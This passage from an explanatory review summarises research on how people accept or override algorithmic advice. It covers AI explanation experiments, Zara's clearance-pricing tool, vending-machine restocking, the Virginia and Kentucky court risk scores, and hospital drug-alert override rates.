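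The explanation appears to have made guesses worse, but part of this effect comes from some strangely low guesses. Across the four groups, 6.4% of final guesses were below 100 dots, and these were more common among people who saw the explanation. Without them, the harm is much smaller, though still just statistically significant. Biermann and colleagues therefore conclude only that the explanation didn't help.

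Participants who saw the explanation probably realized that the algorithm was wrong but had no better estimate of their own. In 13 of the 16 rounds, its estimate was closer to the truth than their average first guess, so many of them would have done better by moving towards it. They took a few rounds to lose faith in the algorithm, moving towards its estimate in the first two rounds and, from the fourth round on, away from it.

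Unlike the explanation, the true answers also gave people a reference point for their own guesses. A person who knew that the last image had 2,000 dots could judge whether the next one seemed to have more or fewer. With this help, participants' average first guesses beat the algorithm in 14 of the 16 rounds. They may therefore have learned more about counting dots than about the algorithm. Biermann and colleagues can't separate these two kinds of learning because they had no group that received the true answers without the advice.

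Another 302 people received both the explanation and the true answers, with the dots spread evenly in every second image. In those images, the areas near the edges were typical and the algorithm's estimates were accurate. Participants followed the algorithm more closely on the even images than on the others. They didn't trust it more where it was biased after seeing it do well on the even images, and they didn't abandon it altogether after seeing it fail. Biermann and colleagues contrast this with the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people saw a model make mistakes but couldn't tell why. An explanation may therefore be most useful for showing users where an error is likely to recur.

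### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that in these experiments the AI alone was still more accurate than people who had seen its explanations. For example, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

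When the AI is that good, anything that makes people accept more of its recommendations will improve their decisions. If the AI in the example at the start of this section were right in 900 of 1,000 cases instead of 800, the same general rise in acceptance would increase the users' right decisions from 870 to 895. The explanation would seem to have helped them, although they had become worse at catching errors and would have made 900 right decisions by always accepting.

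Bansal and colleagues therefore tested explanations with an AI about as accurate as its users. One group of participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, and another did the same for 50 book reviews. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each group. A third group answered 20 questions from an American law school entrance test, on which the AI was right 65% of the time. Participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and they learned the right answer after each question. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words or sentences that supported the AI's answer in the reviews. For the law questions, the explanation was a short argument prepared by one of the researchers.

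On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either the AI or people working alone. But adding explanations did not improve results beyond showing the AI's confidence score. For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights.

This lack of change hid two opposite effects. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern with used-car prices.

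The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights were right about 5% more often than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were obvious to people working alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less, which made its highlights less persuasive. More participants also reported ignoring the AI here than in the other two tasks. An explanation may therefore do less harm to users who can already recognize the AI's errors.

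The confidence score was hard to improve on because it was already informative. Seven of the AI's eight errors on each set of reviews were among the 25 cases with lower confidence. Bansal and colleagues tried to build on this by highlighting evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low, and only for the AI's answer when it was high. People disagreed with the AI more often in the low-confidence cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, since disagreeing helped only when they found the right answer themselves.

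People's opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to whether it improved their accuracy. When beer reviews came with a human expert's highlights, which varied with the AI's confidence, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The group with the highlights was not significantly more accurate.

### Making errors cheap to check

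*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that such results reflect the tasks researchers chose. In most of the earlier experiments, checking the explanation took considerable effort, about as much as doing the task without the AI, so people had little reason to check. The paper reports evidence that people accept less wrong advice when explanations make checking easy enough, even if nothing in the design forces them to think harder.

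In the review experiments, a reader who saw one positive sentence highlighted still had to read the whole review to find out whether it ended badly. By contrast, anyone can check a completed sudoku grid in a minute or two, even though solving it can take half an hour. People can therefore catch an AI's errors quickly if it shows them the whole grid, but not if it only describes its solving strategy.

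In the earlier example about checking time, a one-minute check was worthwhile only if the AI was wrong more than 5% of the time. If an explanation cuts the check to 15 seconds, that threshold falls to 1.25%. Users of an AI that is wrong 4% of the time would then start checking again, and their override rate would rise from zero to 4%, with all the extra overrides correct. A good explanation could therefore increase overrides, although designers often hope that explanations will reduce them.

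This argument may also explain why the fact-checker's search results and quotations helped raters in the second wave of the experiments by Jain and colleagues. A rater could check a sentence against a quotation much faster than by searching the web.

How much effort an explanation saves also depends on the user. A specialist may be able to judge a medical image faster than they can read an explanation of it, while a beginner might have no other practical way to check the AI's recommendation. As users become more skilled, explanations may stop saving them effort.

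### Fitting the explanation to the user's trust

The same explanation could help someone who trusts the AI too little and harm someone who trusts it too much. *Adjust for Trust* tested whether an AI should change its explanations to suit the user's level of trust. Doctors diagnosed 30 fictional patients from descriptions of their symptoms, and lay people answered 30 science questions. For each problem, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

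Before testing any explanations, the researchers looked at how doctors' reliance on the AI varied with their trust in it. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. All four figures count only cases in which the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

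Trust may not explain all of these differences. The figures pool the decisions of 20 doctors, and those who trusted the AI most may have been less skilled at diagnosis, which would also make them more likely to accept its errors. Several later explanation experiments are better evidence because they compared separate groups of people with and without explanations.

When a person's trust was 4 or lower, the AI gave a few sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. At moments of low trust, the supporting explanations reduced the rejection of right advice by 13–31%, depending on the task and on how well the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. At moments of high trust, the reasons for doubt reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23%. Both kinds of explanation also made final decisions at those moments more accurate.

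Showing the same kind of explanation in every case worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting arguments made less accurate decisions than those who never saw any. Supporting arguments shown in every case will include plausible ones for the AI's wrong answers, which *Adjust for Trust* suggests may make the explanations less credible. People may also pay less attention to reasons for doubt if they see them every time.

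Another experiment used a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, with two groups of 30 lay people. The table compares a group whose explanations changed with participants' trust and a group that saw no explanations.

| Moments of low or high trust | No explanations | Explanations fitted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
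| Final decisions right when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Explanations that support a recommendation reduce mistaken overrides, and reasons to doubt it increase correct ones. A system that gives both might have almost the same override rate as before, even though its users have become better at deciding when to override.

Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. In the experiments with supporting explanations, participants had to wait 15 seconds after seeing the AI's advice before they could answer. In a separate test, a compulsory ten-second pause with no explanation improved decisions when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was "thinking" before it gave its answer did not improve decisions.

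A deployed system would also need to estimate how much its users trust it. The researchers tried five ways to do this from earlier cases, such as using the AI's accuracy in the last five cases. The best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust users reported. Asking users after every case would give better information, but might be too disruptive in a busy clinic. Users in the experiments also learned straight away whether the AI had been right, which wouldn't be possible in many clinics.

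In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) measured people's behaviour instead of asking about their trust. Participants had 20 minutes to choose medicines for as many fictional aliens as possible by solving logic puzzles. A few "probe questions" came with a deliberately wrong AI recommendation. After two of these, the researchers could predict with more than 90% accuracy whether a participant belonged to the half who accepted wrong advice most often.

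The researchers then adapted the AI's help to each half. For example, they withheld its recommendation from the more accepting half when the AI was uncertain. That half became more accurate, while the other half did about equally well with every kind of help. The deliberate errors were harmless in a game about aliens, but a hospital would have to keep them from reaching patients.

Past experience also affected how participants used the AI. Those who had always seen its recommendation and explanation before giving their own first answer seemed to learn a different strategy from those who had seen a mix of formats. Changing when an explanation appears could therefore affect experienced users differently from new ones.

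## Field studies of shop managers and judges

Shop managers and judges may use the same algorithm for years, and they have habits, workloads and careers to consider as well as accuracy. In several of the workplaces studied, the override rate stayed high long after people began using the algorithm, and in two American court systems it rose. Most of these studies analyze existing records, which show how often people overrode an algorithm more clearly than why.

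### Zara's old pricing rule

The fashion retailer Zara ends each season with a clearance sale that usually lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Every week, one manager per country decides which prices to cut and by how much. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines what happened when Zara gave these managers a tool that recommended prices.

Before the tool was introduced, managers used a rule of thumb and cut the price of a price category if its remaining stock would outlast the sale. A weekly report estimated how many weeks the stock would last by dividing it by the category's current weekly sales. Managers usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

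This rule can reduce revenue. Suppose shops have 1,000 shirts left, priced at €20, and sell 100 a week, with six weeks left in the sale. The stock would last ten weeks, so under the rule the price is cut. If a price of €10 would clear all 1,000 shirts, the cut would bring in €10,000. Keeping the price at €20 would leave 400 shirts unsold but bring in €12,000.

Managers also cut prices to save themselves work. A country could start the sale with more than 200 categories, each needing a price every week. Under Zara's rules, two categories that reached the same price had to stay together for the rest of the sale, so cutting one category's price to match another's left the manager with one fewer price to set each week.

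The new tool forecast demand and calculated the prices that would bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it gradually in the other countries until 2012, but left the final decision to the managers. Zara expected them to follow the recommendations because their pay rose with revenue. The table shows what they did in the autumn–winter 2010 sale.

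| | Accepted the recommended price | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries where Zara owned the shops (34) | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Franchise countries (22) | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

The override rate was 39% in countries where Zara runs its own stores and almost 54% in the franchises. Managers often cut prices that the tool recommended keeping. The median recommendation was no change from the previous week, while the median decision was a cut of about 20%.

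The managers' overrides were consistent with the old rule. The probability of an override rose by about one percentage point for each additional week the stock would last, in both groups of countries. When managers overrode the tool, they also tended to use one fewer price category than it had recommended.

A heavier workload had opposite effects in the two groups. With each additional category in a product group, managers in Zara's own countries became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. Both responses save effort, since a manager can either override the tool by merging prices or accept its recommendations. The managers for Zara's own countries all worked at its Spanish headquarters, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest they may have felt a need to prove themselves in front of their colleagues. Franchise managers worked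 separately and faced no such comparison.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that these records can't prove habit caused the overrides. But the old rule explains why so many overrides were price cuts on slow-selling stock, which general distrust of the tool would not. Experience may have done little to weaken the habit because a manager who cut a price saw the shirts sell but never saw what the higher price would have earned. The tool's screen also copied the layout of the old reports, with stock and sales speed displayed prominently.

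Zara's managers were not the only ones who often overrode recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a consumer electronics company whose experts were still overriding an inventory tool more than 80% of the time after a year.

### Showing managers what the tool was trying to achieve

Zara changed the screen twice to draw managers' attention to revenue. In summer 2011, the screen began to show the measure that the tool was maximizing, clearance revenue divided by the value of the initial stock at regular prices. If a manager started with stock worth €100,000 and had earned €45,000 from it, the screen would show 45. A year later, Zara added a reference point, the manager's own figure for the same products in the same week of the previous year. A manager who saw 45 could then compare it with, for example, last year's 41.

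The revenue figure alone did not significantly change how often managers accepted recommendations. After Zara added the reference point, acceptance in the franchises rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the trend in Zara's own countries. The franchises' acceptance rate had started at 46.4%, and the increase brought it close to the rate in the other countries.

This was a before-and-after comparison with a control group, not a randomized trial, and all countries received both changes at the same time. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used Zara's own countries as the control group because their managers had helped to design the changes, while the franchise managers had not. If the reference point also made managers in Zara's own countries more accepting, the true effect on the franchises was larger than 9.5 points. If something else happened in the franchises that summer, the true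 effect could have been smaller. The effect seems unlikely to have come from reminding managers that the tool existed, because the first change would have reminded them too.

The effect appeared to depend on how often managers had accepted recommendations before. Acceptance rose by about 15 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations, and fell by about 5 among the quarter who had accepted the most. Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean. Managers whose acceptance rates were unusually low or high partly by chance would probably have moved closer to the average in the next period even without the change.

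The Zara data provide little evidence about the effect of experience. In one analysis, each additional sale for which a country had used the tool was associated with a 1.3-percentage-point increase in acceptance. When Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca controlled for lasting differences between countries and for differences between seasons, the estimate rose to 27 points, which suggests that the data can't separate experience from the passage of time. Average acceptance was still below 70% after both changes, at least three years after many of the managers had started using the tool.

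### Whether the managers' changes helped

The Zara pilot suggests that the recommendations were better on average than the old process. Countries that accepted more of them also tended to earn more from their stock, and both acceptance and revenue rose between 2010 and 2013. But well-run countries might have done better anyway, and the rise in revenue could have had other causes. This evidence also doesn't show which overrides were mistakes. Some may have been correct, since managers occasionally knew about a local holiday or trend missing from the tool's data.

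Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite several studies that link departures from recommendations to worse results, including a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha on merchants who could override a data-driven tool. They also cite some studies in which people's changes helped if they were small and others in which large changes helped. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that both lay people and public servants tend to override algorithms in harmful ways.

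The best way to measure the value of overrides is to choose at random who may make them. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, did this at a large Chinese company that uses an AI to decide how to restock its more than 59,000 smart vending machines, which together sell about 4,000 products. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups. One could not override the AI, one could override it freely, and one could make at most two downward overrides per machine.

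| Workers' power to override | Inventory | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm |

Workers who could override freely reduced inventory, which saves money, but they also lost sales. When the company limited overrides, it kept about two-thirds of the inventory reduction without losing sales. The overrides that the limit prevented would therefore have cut inventory by only about another 0.7 percentage points, while reducing sales by roughly 1%.

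The limit worked because workers made better choices about which products to override. Suppose a worker wants to reduce the AI's order for five products in a machine outside a school. The school is about to close for the holidays, which is a good reason to cut two of them, but the other three changes are hunches. A worker limited to two changes will probably make the two with a good reason. Some overrides evidently used information that the AI lacked, but workers mixed these with less useful ones when overrides were unlimited.

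The limit that Dietvorst and colleagues tested did not improve accuracy, but it was looser and so forced fewer choices. Their participants also had no local knowledge.

Because Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned the workers, the differences between the groups are good evidence of how the power to override affects inventory and sales. The limit on overrides helped most with experienced workers, products whose sales were growing, and products for which workers had strong incentives. The evidence about experience is weaker, because the trial didn't randomly assign experience and workers who stay in the job for years may have been better from the start. Still, the result suggests that experienced workers contribute something a company would lose if it banned overrides altogether. The trial also shows that a company can lower the override rate with a rule, without changing the AI's quality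 or its workers' trust in it.

### What counts as an error in court

American courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime or fail to appear in court. The scores used in Virginia and Kentucky are simple statistical tools, not modern AI. A court official or prosecutor fills in a checklist about the defendant's age, criminal record and circumstances, and adds up the points. Such checklists can be about as accurate as more complicated models. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) built an alternative to Virginia's score using a machine learning method called a random forest, and it was only slightly better at separating high-risk offenders from low-risk ones.

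It's harder to say whether an override is correct in court than in a shop. The score predicts the risk of reoffending, but the recommendation also depends on how much risk lawmakers are willing to accept. A judge may believe the score and still override the recommendation because the defendant is very young or because the judge thinks the crime deserves prison. Even a perfect prediction would not settle such a disagreement.

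### Virginia's sentencing score

In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent record and would normally go to jail or prison. The state wanted to divert the 25% with the lowest risk to probation or another lighter sentence. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, an official ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the judge's form.

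Judges followed 44% of these recommendations and overrode 56%. Overriding one took almost no effort, because a judge who gave the normal sentence was still complying with the state's guidelines and didn't have to explain the decision in writing.

Even the 44% overstates the score's influence, because judges would have diverted some of these defendants anyway. Stevenson and Doleac estimated the recommendation's effect by comparing defendants just below the cutoff, who were recommended for diversion, with almost identical defendants just above it. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. This method, called a regression discontinuity, gives good evidence that the recommendation changed some decisions, but only for defendants close to the cutoff.

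The score's influence then declined. Stevenson and Doleac repeated the comparison for successive two-year periods. The gap at the cutoff was widest in the first two years, had narrowed by 2004–2005, and in most later periods was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35–40% in the later ones, up to 2017, so the override rate rose from roughly 50–55% to 60–65% as judges gained experience.

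Some of that rise may have other causes. The earliest figures come from a pilot that began in six judicial circuits in the late 1990s and used a different version of the score. Virginia raised the cutoff slightly in 2004, which added some higher-risk defendants to the low-risk group, though too few to matter much. It also revised the score in 2013. But the gap at the cutoff began to narrow soon after the statewide launch, and neither the pilot nor the 2013 revision can explain that.

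Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the score may have attracted attention at first because it was new and judges were receiving training, or that judges may have tried it and found it unhelpful. Judges had little chance to learn how accurate it was, because they couldn't see whether a defendant they sent to prison would have reoffended outside. The score also only ranked defendants against one another, so a judge who saw the ticked box didn't know whether the defendant's chance of reoffending was 5% or 25%.

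About nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence. Some of the overrides attributed to judges were therefore partly the prosecutor's decision.

### Reasons for overriding the score

Stevenson and Doleac used their own alternative score to test whether judges overrode the original score because they knew more about defendants' risk. If so, judges should have been harsher with defendants who were more likely to reoffend than the original score suggested, but the study didn't find this pattern. Judges might still have had information that neither score captured, but the records showed no sign of it.

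Sympathy seems to have mattered more. Among defendants with the same risk score and the same normal sentence, judges were more likely to divert those who were young, female or unemployed. Defendants under 23 were 6–7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion than older ones, even though youth raised the risk score. Being under 30 added 13 points, compared with 9 for having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult.

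American courts have long treated young offenders more leniently because they regard them as less to blame. After the score was introduced, the probability of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the score. Leniency towards young people may be a mistake if the only aim of sentencing is to prevent crime, but it may be justified if blame also matters.

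The score did not achieve its official aims. The share of eligible offenders who went to jail or prison hardly changed, because judges became more lenient with those who scored below the cutoff but harsher with those above it. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. These results come from comparing eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the launch, so they depend on the assumption that sentences for the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they had in the years before. The published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) adds that strict adherence to the score would have reduced incarceration but led to harsher sentences for young people.

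### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky had used some kind of score in bail decisions since the 1970s, but not consistently. After an arrest, a court officer calculated the score and described the case to a judge by telephone, and the judge decided on bail within a few minutes. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the score and recommended releasing defendants with low or moderate risk without making them post money. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

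The recommendation was much more lenient than existing practice. About 90% of defendants counted as low or moderate risk, but only 32% of all defendants had been receiving bail without a money requirement. Judges were therefore likely to override the recommendation often, even if they agreed with the score's ranking of defendants.

The next table combines release without money bail, which the law recommended, with total release, which also includes defendants who posted money bail.

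| Period | Release without money bail | Total release of low- and moderate-risk defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2011 | 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants | 63% |
| First months under the law | Up by about 13 percentage points among all defendants | 67% |
| Within a couple of years | Starting to fall back | Below 63% |
| Early 2016 | More than half of the gain gone | – |

The Intercept (2020) reported the 13-point gain and its later decline. The figures for total release come from Stevenson and Doleac's (2018) policy brief for the American Constitution Society. Total release rose much less, presumably because many defendants who no longer had to post money would have raised it anyway.

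The median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overriding the recommendation almost two-thirds of the time. If judges had always followed it, the total release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points instead of 4.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which analyzed more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, concludes that the changes faded as judges returned to their previous habits. It also finds that missed court dates and crime before trial increased along with releases. Some of the overrides may therefore have prevented crimes, though they also kept people in jail who would have caused no trouble.

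The long record clearly shows that judges' behaviour changed and then drifted back, but it's less clear that experience with the score caused the drift. Kentucky stopped using the original version of the score in mid-2013, so judges in 2016 no longer had the tool they received in 2011. Political pressure may also have changed. Stevenson and Doleac note that elected judges tend to become harsher as an election approaches.

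### Sharing the blame

Judges have more to fear from wrongly releasing someone than from wrongly detaining someone. If a person they release commits a violent crime, the public may find out and blame them, but nobody will ever know if a person they detain would have done no harm. Concern for reputation can also lead workers to override an algorithm, but it is stronger for judges. A recommendation can reduce this concern, because a judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can say that the law called for it.

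Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes this with a simple model. A judge requires money bail if

P(detained) × cost of detention < P(misconduct) × cost of blame

P(detained) is the probability that the defendant can't post the money and stays in jail. P(misconduct) is the probability that a defendant released without money bail will commit a crime or miss a court date. Both costs are those the judge personally faces.

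Suppose that half of defendants with money bail stay in jail, and that the judge loses 2 units from each detention and 10 from being blamed for misconduct. Requiring money bail then loses the judge 1 unit on average, so the judge requires it whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10%. If a recommendation to release the defendant halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20%. The judge would then release a defendant with a 15% risk, for example, even though the judge's estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

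Albright tested this using about 131,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the method of calculating the score stayed the same. Judges already had access to the risk levels before the state's law took effect in June 2011, so the main change for low- and moderate-risk defendants was the new recommendation. High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after the law, so they served as a comparison group.

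Before the law took effect, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released without money bail. Afterward, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, which implies that judges overrode a little over half of the recommendations at first. The increase was between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13, all of which counted as low or moderate risk.

Albright also compared defendants just below and at the high-risk threshold of 14 points. Before the law, defendants with 13 points were already 6.1 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those with 14, because judges saw a different risk label. After the law, the gap was 13.7 percentage points. The increase of 7.6 percentage points is an estimate of the recommendation's effect for defendants near the threshold.

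Some judges, however, may not have looked at the risk levels until the law required them to. To check this, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The results suggested that judges had already considered the risk levels in about 81% of cases before the law. Adjusting for the remaining cases lowers the estimate from 7.6 to 6.2 points.

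This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions even when the prediction behind it stays the same. Nobody measured whether judges were thinking about blame, and they may instead have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes or avoid having to give a reason for an override. The study also had only about three months of data from before the law, and it ended before most of the later drift, so it can't show whether the protection from blame wore off.

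Virginia offers some further support for the idea. In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many judges said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for failing to release someone who would not have reoffended. Virginia also has a separate score for sex offenders, which can only raise the recommended maximum sentence. After it was introduced, the average sentence for rape fell by about 24%. Judges gave longer sentences to offenders with high scores, but their greater leniency toward those with low scores outweighed this. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score gave judges a second opinion to point to if they were criticized for a lenient sentence.

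### Differences between judges

Statewide override rates don't show how widely judges differ. In Kentucky, some judges released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. In Virginia, the strictest judges diverted about 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%. Some of the strict judges may have had few alternatives to prison nearby, although diversion was also uncommon in many of Virginia's most populous counties.

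Judges differ in their attitudes toward risk scores as well as in their decisions. Stevenson and Doleac cite a survey in which only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score for nonviolent offenders, while 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience. One judge compared using the score to visiting a psychic. *Judging Risk* similarly found that judges varied widely in how they used risk scores and were divided in their attitudes toward them.

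Because of these differences, a statewide rate can change even if no judge does. Suppose two judges handle equal numbers of cases, and one overrides 30% of recommendations while the other overrides 80%. If half of the first judge's cases move to the second, their combined rate rises from 55% to 67.5%, though neither judge has learned anything or lost trust in the score. Following the same judges over time would avoid this problem.

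Differences in how judges respond to recommendations also affect who benefits from them. In Kentucky, Albright found that the new recommendations helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations. Albright suggests that these judges may have expected less political protection from following the recommendations. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where the score most influenced sentences.

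New Jersey also introduced a risk score, as part of a broad bail reform, but its jail population fell sharply. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the governor appoints the state's judges and that two successive governors supported the reform, whereas judges in Kentucky must win elections. However, New Jersey changed many other bail rules at the same time, so the fall doesn't show how much the judges' incentives mattered.

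## Hospital records

Hospitals have some of the longest records of people overriding software, because their prescribing systems log the warnings they show. When a doctor orders a drug, the system checks the order against a database of doses, allergies and dangerous combinations, and shows a warning if a rule applies. These rules don't learn from use, so apart from the effect of database updates, any change in the override rate must come from the doctors, their patients or the mix of warnings. AI tools that suggest a diagnosis or review a clinician's notes are much newer, and researchers have published little about how often clinicians override them.

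### When dismissing a drug warning is right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug warnings. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also read patients' charts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

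A high override rate doesn't imply that a high share of overrides are inappropriate. The review includes a study by Nanji and colleagues of several types of warning in outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. The last column of the table shows each override rate multiplied by the share of overrides judged inappropriate.

| Reason for the warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 1,000 warnings |
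|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy to the drug | 77.4% | 92% | 62 |
| Patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 686 |
| Interaction with another drug | 60.2% | 12% | 530 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 482 |
| Duplicate of another drug | 28.6% | 82% | 51 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings at almost the same rate, but inappropriate overrides were 11 times as common for the kidney warnings. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss this difference.

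Allergy warnings are often wrong because the recorded allergy is doubtful. A patient who once felt sick after taking morphine may have an "opioid allergy" on file for life. In the 23 studies, doctors' most common reasons for overriding warnings were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

Even an accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if dangerous prescriptions are rare. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the system flags 45 of them along with 796 (8%) of the safe ones. A doctor who never made a mistake would override 796 of the 841 warnings, or 95%. If the hospital halved the number of false alarms, that doctor would still override 90% of the warnings.

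However, a doctor who dismissed every warning unread would have a 100% override rate, only five percentage points above the ideal, and would miss all 45 dangerous prescriptions the system had caught. When most warnings are false, careful and careless doctors can therefore have similar override rates.

In an extreme example from *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy warnings in 2023. The rate was almost the same for warnings about life-threatening reactions (98.5%) as for the others (98.9%). This could mean that nearly all the warnings were false or that clinicians had stopped reading them.

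Some overrides cause harm. Five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug effects, and Poly and colleagues report that all five found an increase after inappropriate overrides. The review doesn't cover the opposite mistake, in which a doctor follows a false warning and withholds a drug the patient needs.

### Override rates that rose with time

*High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) examined 342,338 opioid allergy warnings issued by software at two Boston hospitals between 2004 and 2013. The override rate rose over the decade and reached 89.7% in 2013. But 38.2% of the recorded reactions were problems such as an upset stomach, not true immune reactions. If such entries accumulated in patients' files, a growing share of the warnings would have been false, and doctors would have been right to override more of them.

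Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed 993 doctors at a large hospital in Seoul from July 2016 to December 2017, after the hospital introduced a new records system. The system's designers tried to prevent alert fatigue by making the warnings less intrusive. A coloured message appeared under the prescription as the doctor typed, and they could carry on without clicking anything.

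The doctors received 2.7 million warnings and overrode 61.9% of them. The trend turned upwards at about the twelfth month. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12. The increase was between 1.5 and 9.3 points for the middle half of the doctors, so the rate rose for at least three-quarters of all the doctors. Turnover can't explain the rise, because Cha and colleagues included only doctors who had prescribed in every month.

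The rate rose more among trainees and fellows than among professors, and less among surgeons than among other specialists. It also rose more among doctors who received more warnings. Cha and colleagues suggest that after a year of use, doctors may have become familiar with the system but also tired of its warnings. The number of warnings also increased after the first year, so doctors may have been responding to the heavier load rather than to the passage of time. Nobody checked whether the additional overrides were appropriate, and the monthly updates to the database could have added warnings that were less useful.

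Doctors didn't have to respond to warnings, so the researchers counted an override whenever the order stayed the same. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested this method in the same hospital's emergency department. The method matched two clinicians' verdicts in 95% of the sampled cases. It therefore identifies unchanged orders well, but it can't distinguish doctors who rejected a warning from those who never noticed it.

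In the emergency department, residents overrode 64.2% of warnings and professors 55.9%, contrary to the common belief that senior doctors ignore more warnings because they already know what the warnings will contain. The difference doesn't show the effect of familiarity with the software, since a professor with decades of medical experience could be as new to it as a resident. Doctors also overrode fewer warnings for the most severely ill patients (57.1%) than for the least severely ill (68.6%), perhaps because they took more care when more was at stake.

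### More warnings and repeated warnings

The records that Ancker and colleagues analysed help to separate the effect of the number of warnings from the effect of clinicians' experience with them. Besides drug warnings, the 112 primary care clinicians received reminders about routine care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders when there were three per visit would accept 14% with four and about 10% with five.

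About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats, which the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Clinicians with a higher share of repeats were also less likely to accept reminders, with a 10% lower likelihood for each additional five percentage points. Some of this effect may come from differences in their patients, although the analysis adjusted for how many illnesses the patients had.

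Clinicians were more likely to override a repeated reminder if they had overridden it the first time. They overrode 88% of repeats in that case, compared with 52% if they had first accepted the reminder. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%.

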